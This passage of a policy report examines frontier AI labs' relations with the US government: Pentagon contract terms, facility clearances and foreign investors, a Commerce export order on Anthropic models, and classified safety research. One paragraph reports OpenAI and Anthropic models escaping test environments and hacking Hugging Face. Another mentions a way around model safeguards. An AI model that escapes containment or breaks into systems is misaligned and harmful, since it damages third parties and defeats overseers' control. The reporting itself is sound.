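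That outcome fits fairly well with the commercial-supplier forecast that a lab can walk away. Defense brings in so little of the labs' revenue that they can bear to lose it. But the forecast is also that the two sides will bargain over terms, and the D.C. Circuit has left labs much less room to do that. A lab that dislikes "any lawful use" is now safer turning down the contract at the start than signing with restrictions and enforcing them later.

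The prime-contractor forecast is right that the military will decide how it uses a model, as it does with a missile. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply models for lawful use on classified networks. But Lockheed accepts such terms partly because it has few other customers, whereas the labs earn most of their money elsewhere. The labs have given up their say over what one customer does, but they still control the product and the rest of their business. Their agreement shows that the Pentagon can negotiate favorable terms, not that the labs depend on it.

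The state-direction forecast best explains the course of the dispute, because the government relied on threats and penalties when ordinary bargaining failed. If a higher court revived the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, a lab's refusal could again endanger its civilian business, and labs would have very little independence left. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, in which case some of the pressure and any later concessions might never become public. Still, Anthropic does not appear to have given up its two restrictions after nine months of pressure.

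## Security clearances, foreign investors and export controls

A lab's staff can't see classified information until the government has cleared the company, even after the lab and the Pentagon have agreed on terms. This facility clearance applies to the company and depends on who runs and owns it, whereas an authorization to operate covers one system on one network. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles facility clearances for the Pentagon under the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules bind companies that work with classified information.

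### How a company gets a facility clearance

The main rules are in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for startups, describes the paperwork. A lab would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Sponsorship.** A company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency with classified work to offer must sponsor it, or a contractor that already has a clearance can do so. Palantir, for example, could sponsor a lab whose engineers it needed on a classified project.
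2. **Cleared officers.** The lab names its senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. All three need personal clearances, and the last two must be employees and US citizens.
3. **Forms.** The lab signs a security agreement with the Pentagon and fills in Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about its foreign owners, income and business ties.
4. **Decision.** DCSA looks at the lab's record and decides whether foreigners have too much power over it. It can grant an interim clearance while it finishes investigating. A lab that wants to store classified material in its own offices needs a further approval.

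A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors will see anything classified. A lab would have to meet that standard to take over Maven from Palantir, but one that only supplies a model can leave much of the classified work to cleared people at other companies.

The current version of Form 328 took effect in May 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)* explains that companies must now trace the whole chain of ownership behind anyone who holds 5 percent or more. They must also add up foreign holdings by country and report any total of at least 5 percent. The threshold for detailed information on foreign revenue fell from 30 percent of total revenue to 15 percent. A lab with customers worldwide may well pass 15 percent, so it could have a lot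 to disclose about its revenue alone.

### Remedies for foreign influence

The government considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign person or government has enough power over its management to expose classified information or disrupt classified work. According to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the power counts even if nobody is using it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can't clear such a company until the agency and the company have put a remedy in place, although a company that already has a clearance may be able to keep it while they negotiate.

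There are five standard remedies for foreign ownership, listed here from mildest to most severe:

| Remedy | When it applies | What happens to the foreign investor |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor can't choose a director | The board formally shuts it out of classified information and of posts that could influence classified work |
| Security control agreement | The investor can choose a director but doesn't control the company | It keeps its director, but at least one cleared American outsider joins the board |
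| Special security agreement | The investor effectively controls the company | It keeps a voice on the board but not a majority |
| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively controls the company | Three cleared Americans cast its votes |
| Voting trust | The investor effectively controls the company | Three cleared Americans cast its votes and also take legal title to its holding |

Proxy agreements and voting trusts are the harshest remedies for the investor but can be easier for the company. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that a company under a special security agreement may need a finding that its access to top secret and other highly sensitive material won't harm national security. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need that finding, because the foreign owner no longer runs the company. The owner keeps a say only in a few drastic steps, such as a merger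 or bankruptcy.

### A Gulf fund with 3 percent of a lab

All the frontier labs except Google have taken money from Gulf investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and later received SpaceX shares in exchange.

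None of these investors appears to have published what percentage of a lab it owns, but the funding rounds give a rough idea. MGX was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation, according to UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026). The whole round bought about 8 percent of the company, and MGX would have had to invest $11.4 billion, more than a third of the total, to get 3 percent. Qatar's fund took part in an earlier $13 billion round at a $183 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), and that entire round bought about 7 percent. MGX has also joined other rounds, so its total stake could be higher than these figures suggest. Still, 3 percent is a reasonable guess for a large Gulf stake in Anthropic, though it may be too high.

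Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund owns 3 percent of a lab and has no right to choose a director or veto decisions. The lab would probably need a board resolution at most. Corporate Compliance Insights says a minority stake may need a remedy starting at 5 percent, so this one might not need any. But the lab would have to add the fund's shares to other Emirati holdings. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that helped found MGX, also invested in Anthropic in 2024, and a second Emirati stake of 2 percent would bring the total to 5 percent. DCSA also considers whether a foreign government owns any of the company. It could reasonably worry more about a fund chaired by a national security adviser than about a Canadian pension fund with the same stake.

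If the same fund could name one director, the lab would need a security control agreement, even if the fund still owned only 3 percent. The lab would have to add a cleared outside director, set up a permanent committee of cleared board members to oversee its classified work, and report to DCSA every year. The fund's director could take part in discussions about products and budgets but couldn't see anything classified. A right to veto board decisions could also require stricter measures.

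Once Anthropic lists its shares, its founders and its independent trust will control board elections, so a small investor would have almost no chance of winning a seat by voting. The investor would need a contractual right to one, and no Gulf fund is publicly known to have such a right. Anthropic also has a class of non-voting shares, mainly for strategic business partners.

Small Gulf stakes haven't kept SpaceX out of classified work. Two Abu Dhabi companies invested in it in 2022, and it still launches American spy satellites. A lab would be in greater danger if it needed a Gulf investor's money to pay its computing bills. The rules on foreign influence cover loans and contracts as well as shares, and the remedies include ending a foreign loan or showing that the company could survive without foreign backers. Anthropic once refused Gulf money partly because of national security, so its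 leaders evidently saw some risk.

### Foreign researchers and separate subsidiaries

A lab can get a facility clearance while employing foreign researchers, but normally only US citizens can hold a personal clearance. The eCFR also requires companies under the four stricter remedies to have a technology control plan, which can include special badges, escorts and separate work areas for staff who aren't citizens. A researcher from India or France could help train the public model but couldn't see how a government version performed on classified reports. A smaller group would have to fix problems with that version, and it might not include the people who understood the model best.

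A lab can limit the disruption by putting its classified work in a separate subsidiary. This makes sense when a foreign company owns the whole business, because a proxy agreement requires an American company that can operate independently of its owner. A board resolution or a security control agreement is usually enough for small foreign stakes, so a lab with a 3 percent Gulf investor doesn't need a subsidiary. It might still want one, because DCSA considers parent and subsidiary separately and may decide that the parent doesn't need a clearance.

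The parent still matters when a subsidiary holds the contract, because DCSA looks at owners all the way up the chain and the subsidiary would depend on the parent for new models. The arrangement would work best if the parent delivered a finished model and the subsidiary did all the tuning and support that involved classified data.

Companies can't use their facility clearances in advertising, which may be one reason so little is known about the labs' own. None of the labs appears to have published the level of its clearance or which part of the company holds it. Some of their work gives strong hints:

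| Lab | Public evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It promised to send engineers with security clearances to help military commands | OpenAI or an affiliate probably has a facility clearance |
| Anthropic | It tested a model with the Energy Department in a top secret environment in 2024 | Some part of Anthropic probably had one by then |
| Google | It agreed to brief officials in classified settings | Some part of Google probably has one |
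| SpaceX, including xAI | It launches spy satellites | SpaceX almost certainly has one, but it may not cover xAI's staff |

xAI signed its 2025 Pentagon agreement through a company called AIQ Phase LLC. That would be consistent with a separate cleared subsidiary, but companies set up separate legal entities for many reasons.

### The proposed rule for unclassified contracts

In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending ownership checks to companies with unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, as Congress had asked in the defense act for fiscal 2020. Under the proposal, described in Federal Register (2026), a company would have to file Form 328 before winning a contract. If the Pentagon found a foreign-ownership risk that it thought the company could reduce, the company would have 90 days from the award to reduce it. The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect nearly 38,000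 companies, including unsuccessful bidders and subcontractors.

Commercial products would be exempt, apparently including ordinary licenses for ChatGPT or Gemini. But a senior official could remove the exemption for a contract involving sensitive data, systems or processes. A chatbot that reads the military's internal documents seems a likely candidate. The Pentagon hadn't yet chosen the official. Contract lawyers and procurement groups complained that the commercial exemption was unclear and that the rule could slow purchases, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

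The proposal might also not cover the labs' most important agreements. It would amend the rules for ordinary defense contracts, but the labs' 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules. The comment period closed on July 6. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington expected a final rule later in the year, but none appears to have come out by early December.

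### Two export regimes

Clearance rules protect information that the government has classified. Export rules also restrict a great deal of unclassified technology, and they apply to companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon. The United States has two main systems:

- **Arms.** The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They cover weapons and other military items on a list called the US Munitions List, along with related software, technical data and services.
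- **Dual-use goods.** The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations. They cover products and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips.

Under both systems, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law generally treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a license. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" under the Commerce rules. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign for this purpose, so the rule mostly affects staff on temporary visas.

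A Gulf investor with a 3 percent stake wouldn't make a lab foreign-owned under the arms export rules, which set the threshold at more than 50 percent of the votes, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control*. But the lab would still need permission to give the investor's staff controlled technical data.

### When a military model could count as an arm

A model's status under the arms regime depends mainly on whether the developer designed it for something on the Munitions List and whether it contains technical data about such an item. A model doesn't fall under the regime just because soldiers use it, and neither does an ordinary laptop.

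A version of Claude that refuses less and reads more languages would probably stay outside the regime, since it does much the same things as the civilian version. A model trained to steer a particular missile would be much more likely to fall inside it, as would one trained on restricted repair manuals for a fighter jet, if someone could get it to reproduce them. OpenAI's work with Anduril on drone defense is harder to classify. A model that summarizes reports for an operator resembles office software, but one built into an interceptor's targeting system might count as part of a weapon.

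No public ruling seems to settle how these rules apply to a tuned language model. An unsure lab could ask the State Department to decide. If the department decided that the model was a defense article, the lab would generally need permission before its foreign researchers could work with the controlled version, even if nothing about it was classified. The lab would then have a strong reason to keep its military tuning light or to separate that work from the rest of the company, which would make the rest of the company less like a prime contractor.

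### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied the dual-use rules to a lab's main civilian products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had just released. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

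The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American companies.

The administration said it acted because Amazon had warned of a way around the models' safeguards and Anthropic hadn't responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The fear was that people could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

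On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted. The main controls ended about 18 days after the first letter. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations, so some conditions may have remained.

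Commerce had used this kind of private notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, many times before. It had mostly told chip companies that they needed a license to deal with particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. There are four main doubts about whether it was lawful:

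- **Remote access.** A customer who types a question into Claude doesn't receive a copy of the model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had concluded that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- **The model itself.** Earlier controls covered weights or source code. Controlled "technology" normally means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
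- **Worldwide reach.** The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered every foreigner, including Canadians.
- **Process.** Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology. Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published their letter.

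The objection about remote access is probably the most serious, because Commerce would have to explain why its own published advice was wrong. The government has a better case on the facts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on a risk evaluation and that this kind of letter didn't require an interagency review. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. No ruling on the merits appears to be public.

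### Control without a purchase

Fortune (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had largely dropped Anthropic as a supplier, and that Hegseth celebrated the shutdown as proof that he had been right to drop the company. But Commerce could still shut down Anthropic's best products in a day.

Commerce also got a commitment in return for easing the controls. According to Lutnick's second letter, Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards and on the release of these models. The Pentagon had tried for months to get Anthropic to drop two restrictions and failed, even with a $200 million agreement at stake. Anthropic may have found Commerce's request easier to accept because it already believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. But the shutdown must have given it a strong reason to settle quickly.

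On June 26 another developer, which Mayer Brown doesn't name, released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. This is good evidence for the state-direction forecast, and better than the shutdown alone, because it suggests that the threat of punishment can influence a company that the government hasn't punished.

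A large civilian business makes a lab less dependent on the Pentagon, but it also gives the Commerce Department more to restrict. Lockheed's foreign sales already need U.S. government approval, so its customers expect licenses and delays. A sudden license requirement would be much more disruptive for a lab, because it sells instant access worldwide and employs researchers from many countries. The lab could reduce the damage by checking its users' nationality in advance, so that a future order would affect only foreigners. That would protect its American sales but make the next order easier for the government to justify.

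## What secrecy does to safety research

The Commerce Department's June order limited who could use Anthropic's newest models. The government can also limit what a lab tells people about its models, including their faults. This matters for safety because researchers usually find mistakes in each other's work by reading it.

### How a lab's research can become secret

A lab's research can become secret in five main ways:

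1. **Classified inputs.** Under the executive order that governs most classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. Research that a lab does for itself normally falls outside that limit. But if the lab's engineers test a model on classified reports, any results that reveal the contents are classified too. The military briefings that labs can receive under their 2025 agreements could have the same effect.
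2. **Contract clauses.** A standard clause in defense contracts stops a company from releasing even unclassified information about the work without approval, with an exception for some basic research. The labs' 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, so they could have negotiated looser terms. No publication clause from those awards appears to be public.
3. **Prepublication review.** People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to let the government review what they write on related subjects, for the rest of their lives. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although it didn't claim that the book contained classified information.
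4. **Patent secrecy orders.** Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defense agency considers it dangerous, even if the inventor paid for all the work. A lab can usually avoid this by not applying for a patent.
5. **Informal requests.** In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A lab can refuse a request, but Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models offline only two weeks earlier.

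Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. No similar rule covers AI safety or cryptography. In the government's view, the act applies even to data that a private citizen worked out from public physics, so a chatbot that produced a workable bomb design could create secret information without anyone intending it to. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled whether the act can lawfully cover private work.

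### A failure found on classified data

Suppose a lab's cleared engineers have a model summarize 500 classified intelligence reports. Analysts marked some of the judgments in those reports as "low confidence", but the model leaves that warning out of 40 summaries. Doctors and lawyers who use the public version of the model would want to know about this too.

The engineers can't show the reports or the summaries to colleagues who lack clearances. They can write a general description, such as "the model sometimes drops low-confidence warnings from long reports", and ask the agency that supplied the data to confirm that the description is unclassified. The agency may refuse, because a weakness in a system that analysts rely on can itself be classified. If the agency confirms this, the lab's uncleared safety team can invent 500 similar reports and repeat the test on the public model.

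| Who wants to know | The classified reports and summaries | The approved description | The same failure on invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's uncleared safety team | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | Only with a clearance and a need to see them | Yes, if the contract allows it | Usually |
| The public | No | Only if the Pentagon agrees to its release | Usually, though the lab may have to leave out where the idea came from |

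If the invented reports produce the same failure, the lab can study it like any other fault in a commercial product. If they don't, the uncleared team can't check whether the real reports have some feature that the invented ones lack or the engineers made a mistake.

### What Anthropic needed from the nuclear agency

Anthropic has used invented data in a similar way with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. Anthropic wanted a classifier, a program that labels text, to spot people using Claude to work on nuclear weapons. It knew how to build one but not which questions it should flag, because the people who know what a bomb-maker needs to ask mostly work for the government, and much of what they know is secret.

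Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in the top secret tests that began in April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that after a year of this testing, the agency drew up a list of warning signs, classified at a level low enough for Anthropic's team to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran hundreds of invented prompts through it, and sent the results to the agency to check. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

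The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, whereas such conversations are rare in real life. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program that reads several flagged conversations together correctly classified those as harmless.

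The NNSA's work with Anthropic is a good case for limited secrecy. The NNSA kept its most dangerous knowledge to itself, while Anthropic got a safeguard it couldn't have built alone and offered to share the approach with other labs. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the list of warning signs, so a university physicist has no way to notice if the NNSA left one out.

### Fewer reviewers, and failures that only one lab knows about

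How much a lab loses by keeping a result secret depends partly on how hard the result is to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) made public two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is subtler. Even when a computer has checked a proof, human experts may need to confirm that it proves the right thing.

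Many safety results are more like the AES attack. Nobody can run one short program and confirm that a model rarely deceives its users. A reviewer has to ask whether the test situations were realistic and whether the model could tell it was being tested. A few colleagues with security clearances will probably miss problems that a larger field would catch.

Secrecy can also stop one lab from learning from another's accidents. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had done the same kind of thing three times. OpenAI's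 disclosure may or may not have led Anthropic to look, but if OpenAI's models had escaped during a classified exercise, other labs might have heard nothing and had less reason to check their own models.

### The White House's unpublished framework

While these break-ins were coming to light, the administration was privately negotiating safety measures with the labs. An executive order in early June had called for a voluntary framework, due by August 1, under which developers would give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models the framework covers. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria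 are public. Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

On August 4 officials showed a draft of the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they wouldn't publish it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says open-source developers mostly missed the preview. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies that hadn't seen the terms might not volunteer for review.

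Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that national security was at stake and that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right. A published test would help attackers learn what the models can do, and labs could train their models to do well on it. Publishing the deadlines, the appeals process and the names of the reviewers would carry much less risk. A Semafor columnist suspects instead that the government hadn't yet worked out much to hide. Some people at the August meeting also felt they had received little guidance.

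The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials refused to release key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. The framework is seven pages long. One of the exemptions the government claims for it covers properly classified information, so officials apparently treat at least part of it as classified. If so, the executives at the August meeting either had clearances or saw something less sensitive.

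The review may also be stricter than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens it to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he doesn't name. The government may well have had good reasons, but researchers at other labs can't learn from a rejection without knowing which model it was or what was wrong with it.

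### The request to pause cryptography research

By the end of 2026 the government was also trying to control research on the mathematics behind encryption. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. In early December the press reported that the NSA had asked labs to pause this work.

Accounts differ on whether the labs complied. A joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), announced no pause. The companies said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods. VandeHei wrote the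 next day that it was unclear whether every lab had paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused, and one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. Reuters is probably right, at least about some of the work. Anthropic still published research on another kind of cryptography on November 30, so any pause at Anthropic didn't stop all publication.

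Outsiders had no good way of knowing whether the labs were withholding encryption breakthroughs. On November 28, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook gave a reason to suspect that they weren't. A week later, two labs said they had found weaknesses and told the government.

Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that would go further. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

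The dispute is partly about safety research, because the labs say they test their models' code-breaking abilities to learn what the models can do before releasing them. If a pause covers those tests, the labs will know less about the models they are about to sell.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, replied to the reports before the joint statement came out. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over when to disclose a discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the question, but many cryptographers without one would agree. The joint statement cites her argument with approval, which is somewhat awkward because the two companies had reportedly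 paused.

The best argument for the NSA's side is that someone could steal the labs' work. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China would use it to break encryption. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such research and when.

Secrecy helps most if it lasts until people have replaced the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. According to one of Reuters' sources, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A follower might need more than 90 days to find the same weaknesses, but if those estimates are right, the secret could easily get out before the encryption is replaced. That is a reason to replace it quickly, as the NSA has urged. It also supports Goldwasser's distinction between withholding an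 attack, which gives defenders some time, and pausing research, which may leave them unaware of the next weakness.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers around 1980

The NSA has tried to restrain civilian cryptographers before. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting papers at a conference. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the talks went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office, at the agency's request, put secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler from a group in Seattle. The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests. In 1980 the agency offered to fund part of Leonard Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation. Adleman, who had helped invent the widely used RSA encryption system,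 objected because he feared the agency would classify his results.

In 1981 a study group recommended a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers didn't have to make them. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even this voluntary review.

The reported proposal for a first look at AI findings resembles the 1981 arrangement, but a clearance requirement would be much stricter because it would control who may do the research at all. The agency is also in a stronger position than in 1980, when it faced scattered academics who needed little more than paper and a university computer. The most advanced AI work depends on unreleased models at a few companies, so the agency can stop much of it by calling those companies. They also have far more to lose than a professor did if they annoy the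 government.

The cryptography findings came from the companies' own tests of unreleased models, and there is no sign that the companies ran those tests under a Pentagon contract. The request therefore fits the state-direction forecast better than Dubach's, which implies that secrecy will spread through the labs along with their defense contracts.

### Secrets that belong to the labs

Labs also withhold much of their safety evidence for ordinary business reasons. They rarely publish their full training methods or all the internal tests that went badly. The Intercept quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer, criticizing the labs' published risk forecasts for offering little evidence and emphasizing dangers that suit the companies. Khlaaf wants independent assessments instead.

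A company can lift its own secrecy whenever it likes, show its results to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, or hand them over when a court orders it to. But it can't waive the government's secrecy, and an employee who leaks classified information may go to prison. Each kind of secrecy can also make the other harder to challenge. The Pentagon cited both when it redacted the labs' contracts, and a reader can't tell which accounts for more of the redactions. Classification rules forbid officials to classify information merely to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders have difficulty detecting violations.

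There appears to be no documented case of the US government classifying a lab's alignment research, meaning research on getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The closest known cases involve the NNSA's nuclear knowledge, a test of hacking abilities, and a request about cryptography. A classified alignment project might well leave no public trace, so the absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most kinds of research. Any such project would most likely involve the military versions of the models, for which the government supplies the data and pays for the work.

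## Whether military testing requirements improve AI safety

Military work can make safety research harder to share, but it could also make models safer if the Pentagon demanded better evidence than civilian customers do. Weapons makers have supplied such evidence for decades through what engineers call assurance, the process of collecting enough evidence about a system to justify relying on it.

### How the military checks a weapon

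Take a gun that shoots down drones near an air base. Assurance would involve roughly four kinds of work:

1. **Stated requirements.** The Pentagon writes down what the gun must do in terms that a tester can measure, such as hitting 90 percent of small drones within a kilometer.
2. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers list the ways the gun could hurt the wrong people, such as mistaking a light aircraft for a drone. They estimate how bad and how likely each one is, then change the design to reduce the worst risks.
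3. **Independent testing.** The manufacturer tests the gun first. Soldiers then use it in realistic conditions, and people who work for neither the manufacturer nor the office buying it judge the results.
4. **Failure records.** When the gun fails, someone records what happened, finds the cause and checks that the repair worked.

AI labs do versions of all four, but they mostly set their own requirements and judge their own results.

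### A language-model mistake on the hazard grid

The Pentagon's standard for hazard analysis, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and probability. The percentages below come from the standard's example scale.

| Probability | Catastrophic (a death) | Critical (lasting disability) | Marginal (lost workdays) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
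| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The assessed level of risk determines who may accept it. A program manager can accept a medium risk, but a high risk needs the approval of the service's top acquisition official.

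Suppose a language model summarizes files on possible targets and leaves out an analyst's note that one building is now a school. People could die, so the severity is "catastrophic". The probability is much harder to estimate. If testers ran 1,000 files and the model never left out such a note, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, which counts as "occasional". They would need to run about 3 million files without a failure to be reasonably sure that the mistake was "improbable".

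Even then, the estimate would hold only for files like the ones in the test and for the same version of the model. The model may also give different answers to the same question. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarize. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it gave a different list for no apparent reason.

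The grade also depends on whether the engineers measure the risk per summary or per year. If the model makes this mistake once in 100,000 summaries, the risk per summary is "remote" and the grade is "serious". But a headquarters that produces 300 summaries a day would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one such mistake in a year, which is "frequent" and raises the grade to "high". The omission does no harm if the officer also reads the original file.

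The standard addresses part of this problem. Because the failure probability of software is hard to estimate, it uses how much control the software has over the hazard instead. A model that advises an officer therefore needs less scrutiny than one that fires a gun, which is sensible if the officer really checks the advice. For the most dangerous software, engineers must also analyze the code, but a language model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

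### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Developers of autonomous weapons must follow MIL-STD-882E and the extra rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and some less autonomous ones. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it lays out requirements, but it doesn't ban any particular weapon.

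A new autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

1. **First review.** Before formal development, three senior officials check that the design lets commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment". They also check that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't stay within its limits on time and area.
2. **Testing.** Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for behavior that nobody expected. They also confirm that its developers can reprogram it quickly.
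3. **Second review.** Before troops use the weapon, senior officials check the test results, the operators' training and a legal review.
4. **Monitoring.** The military watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

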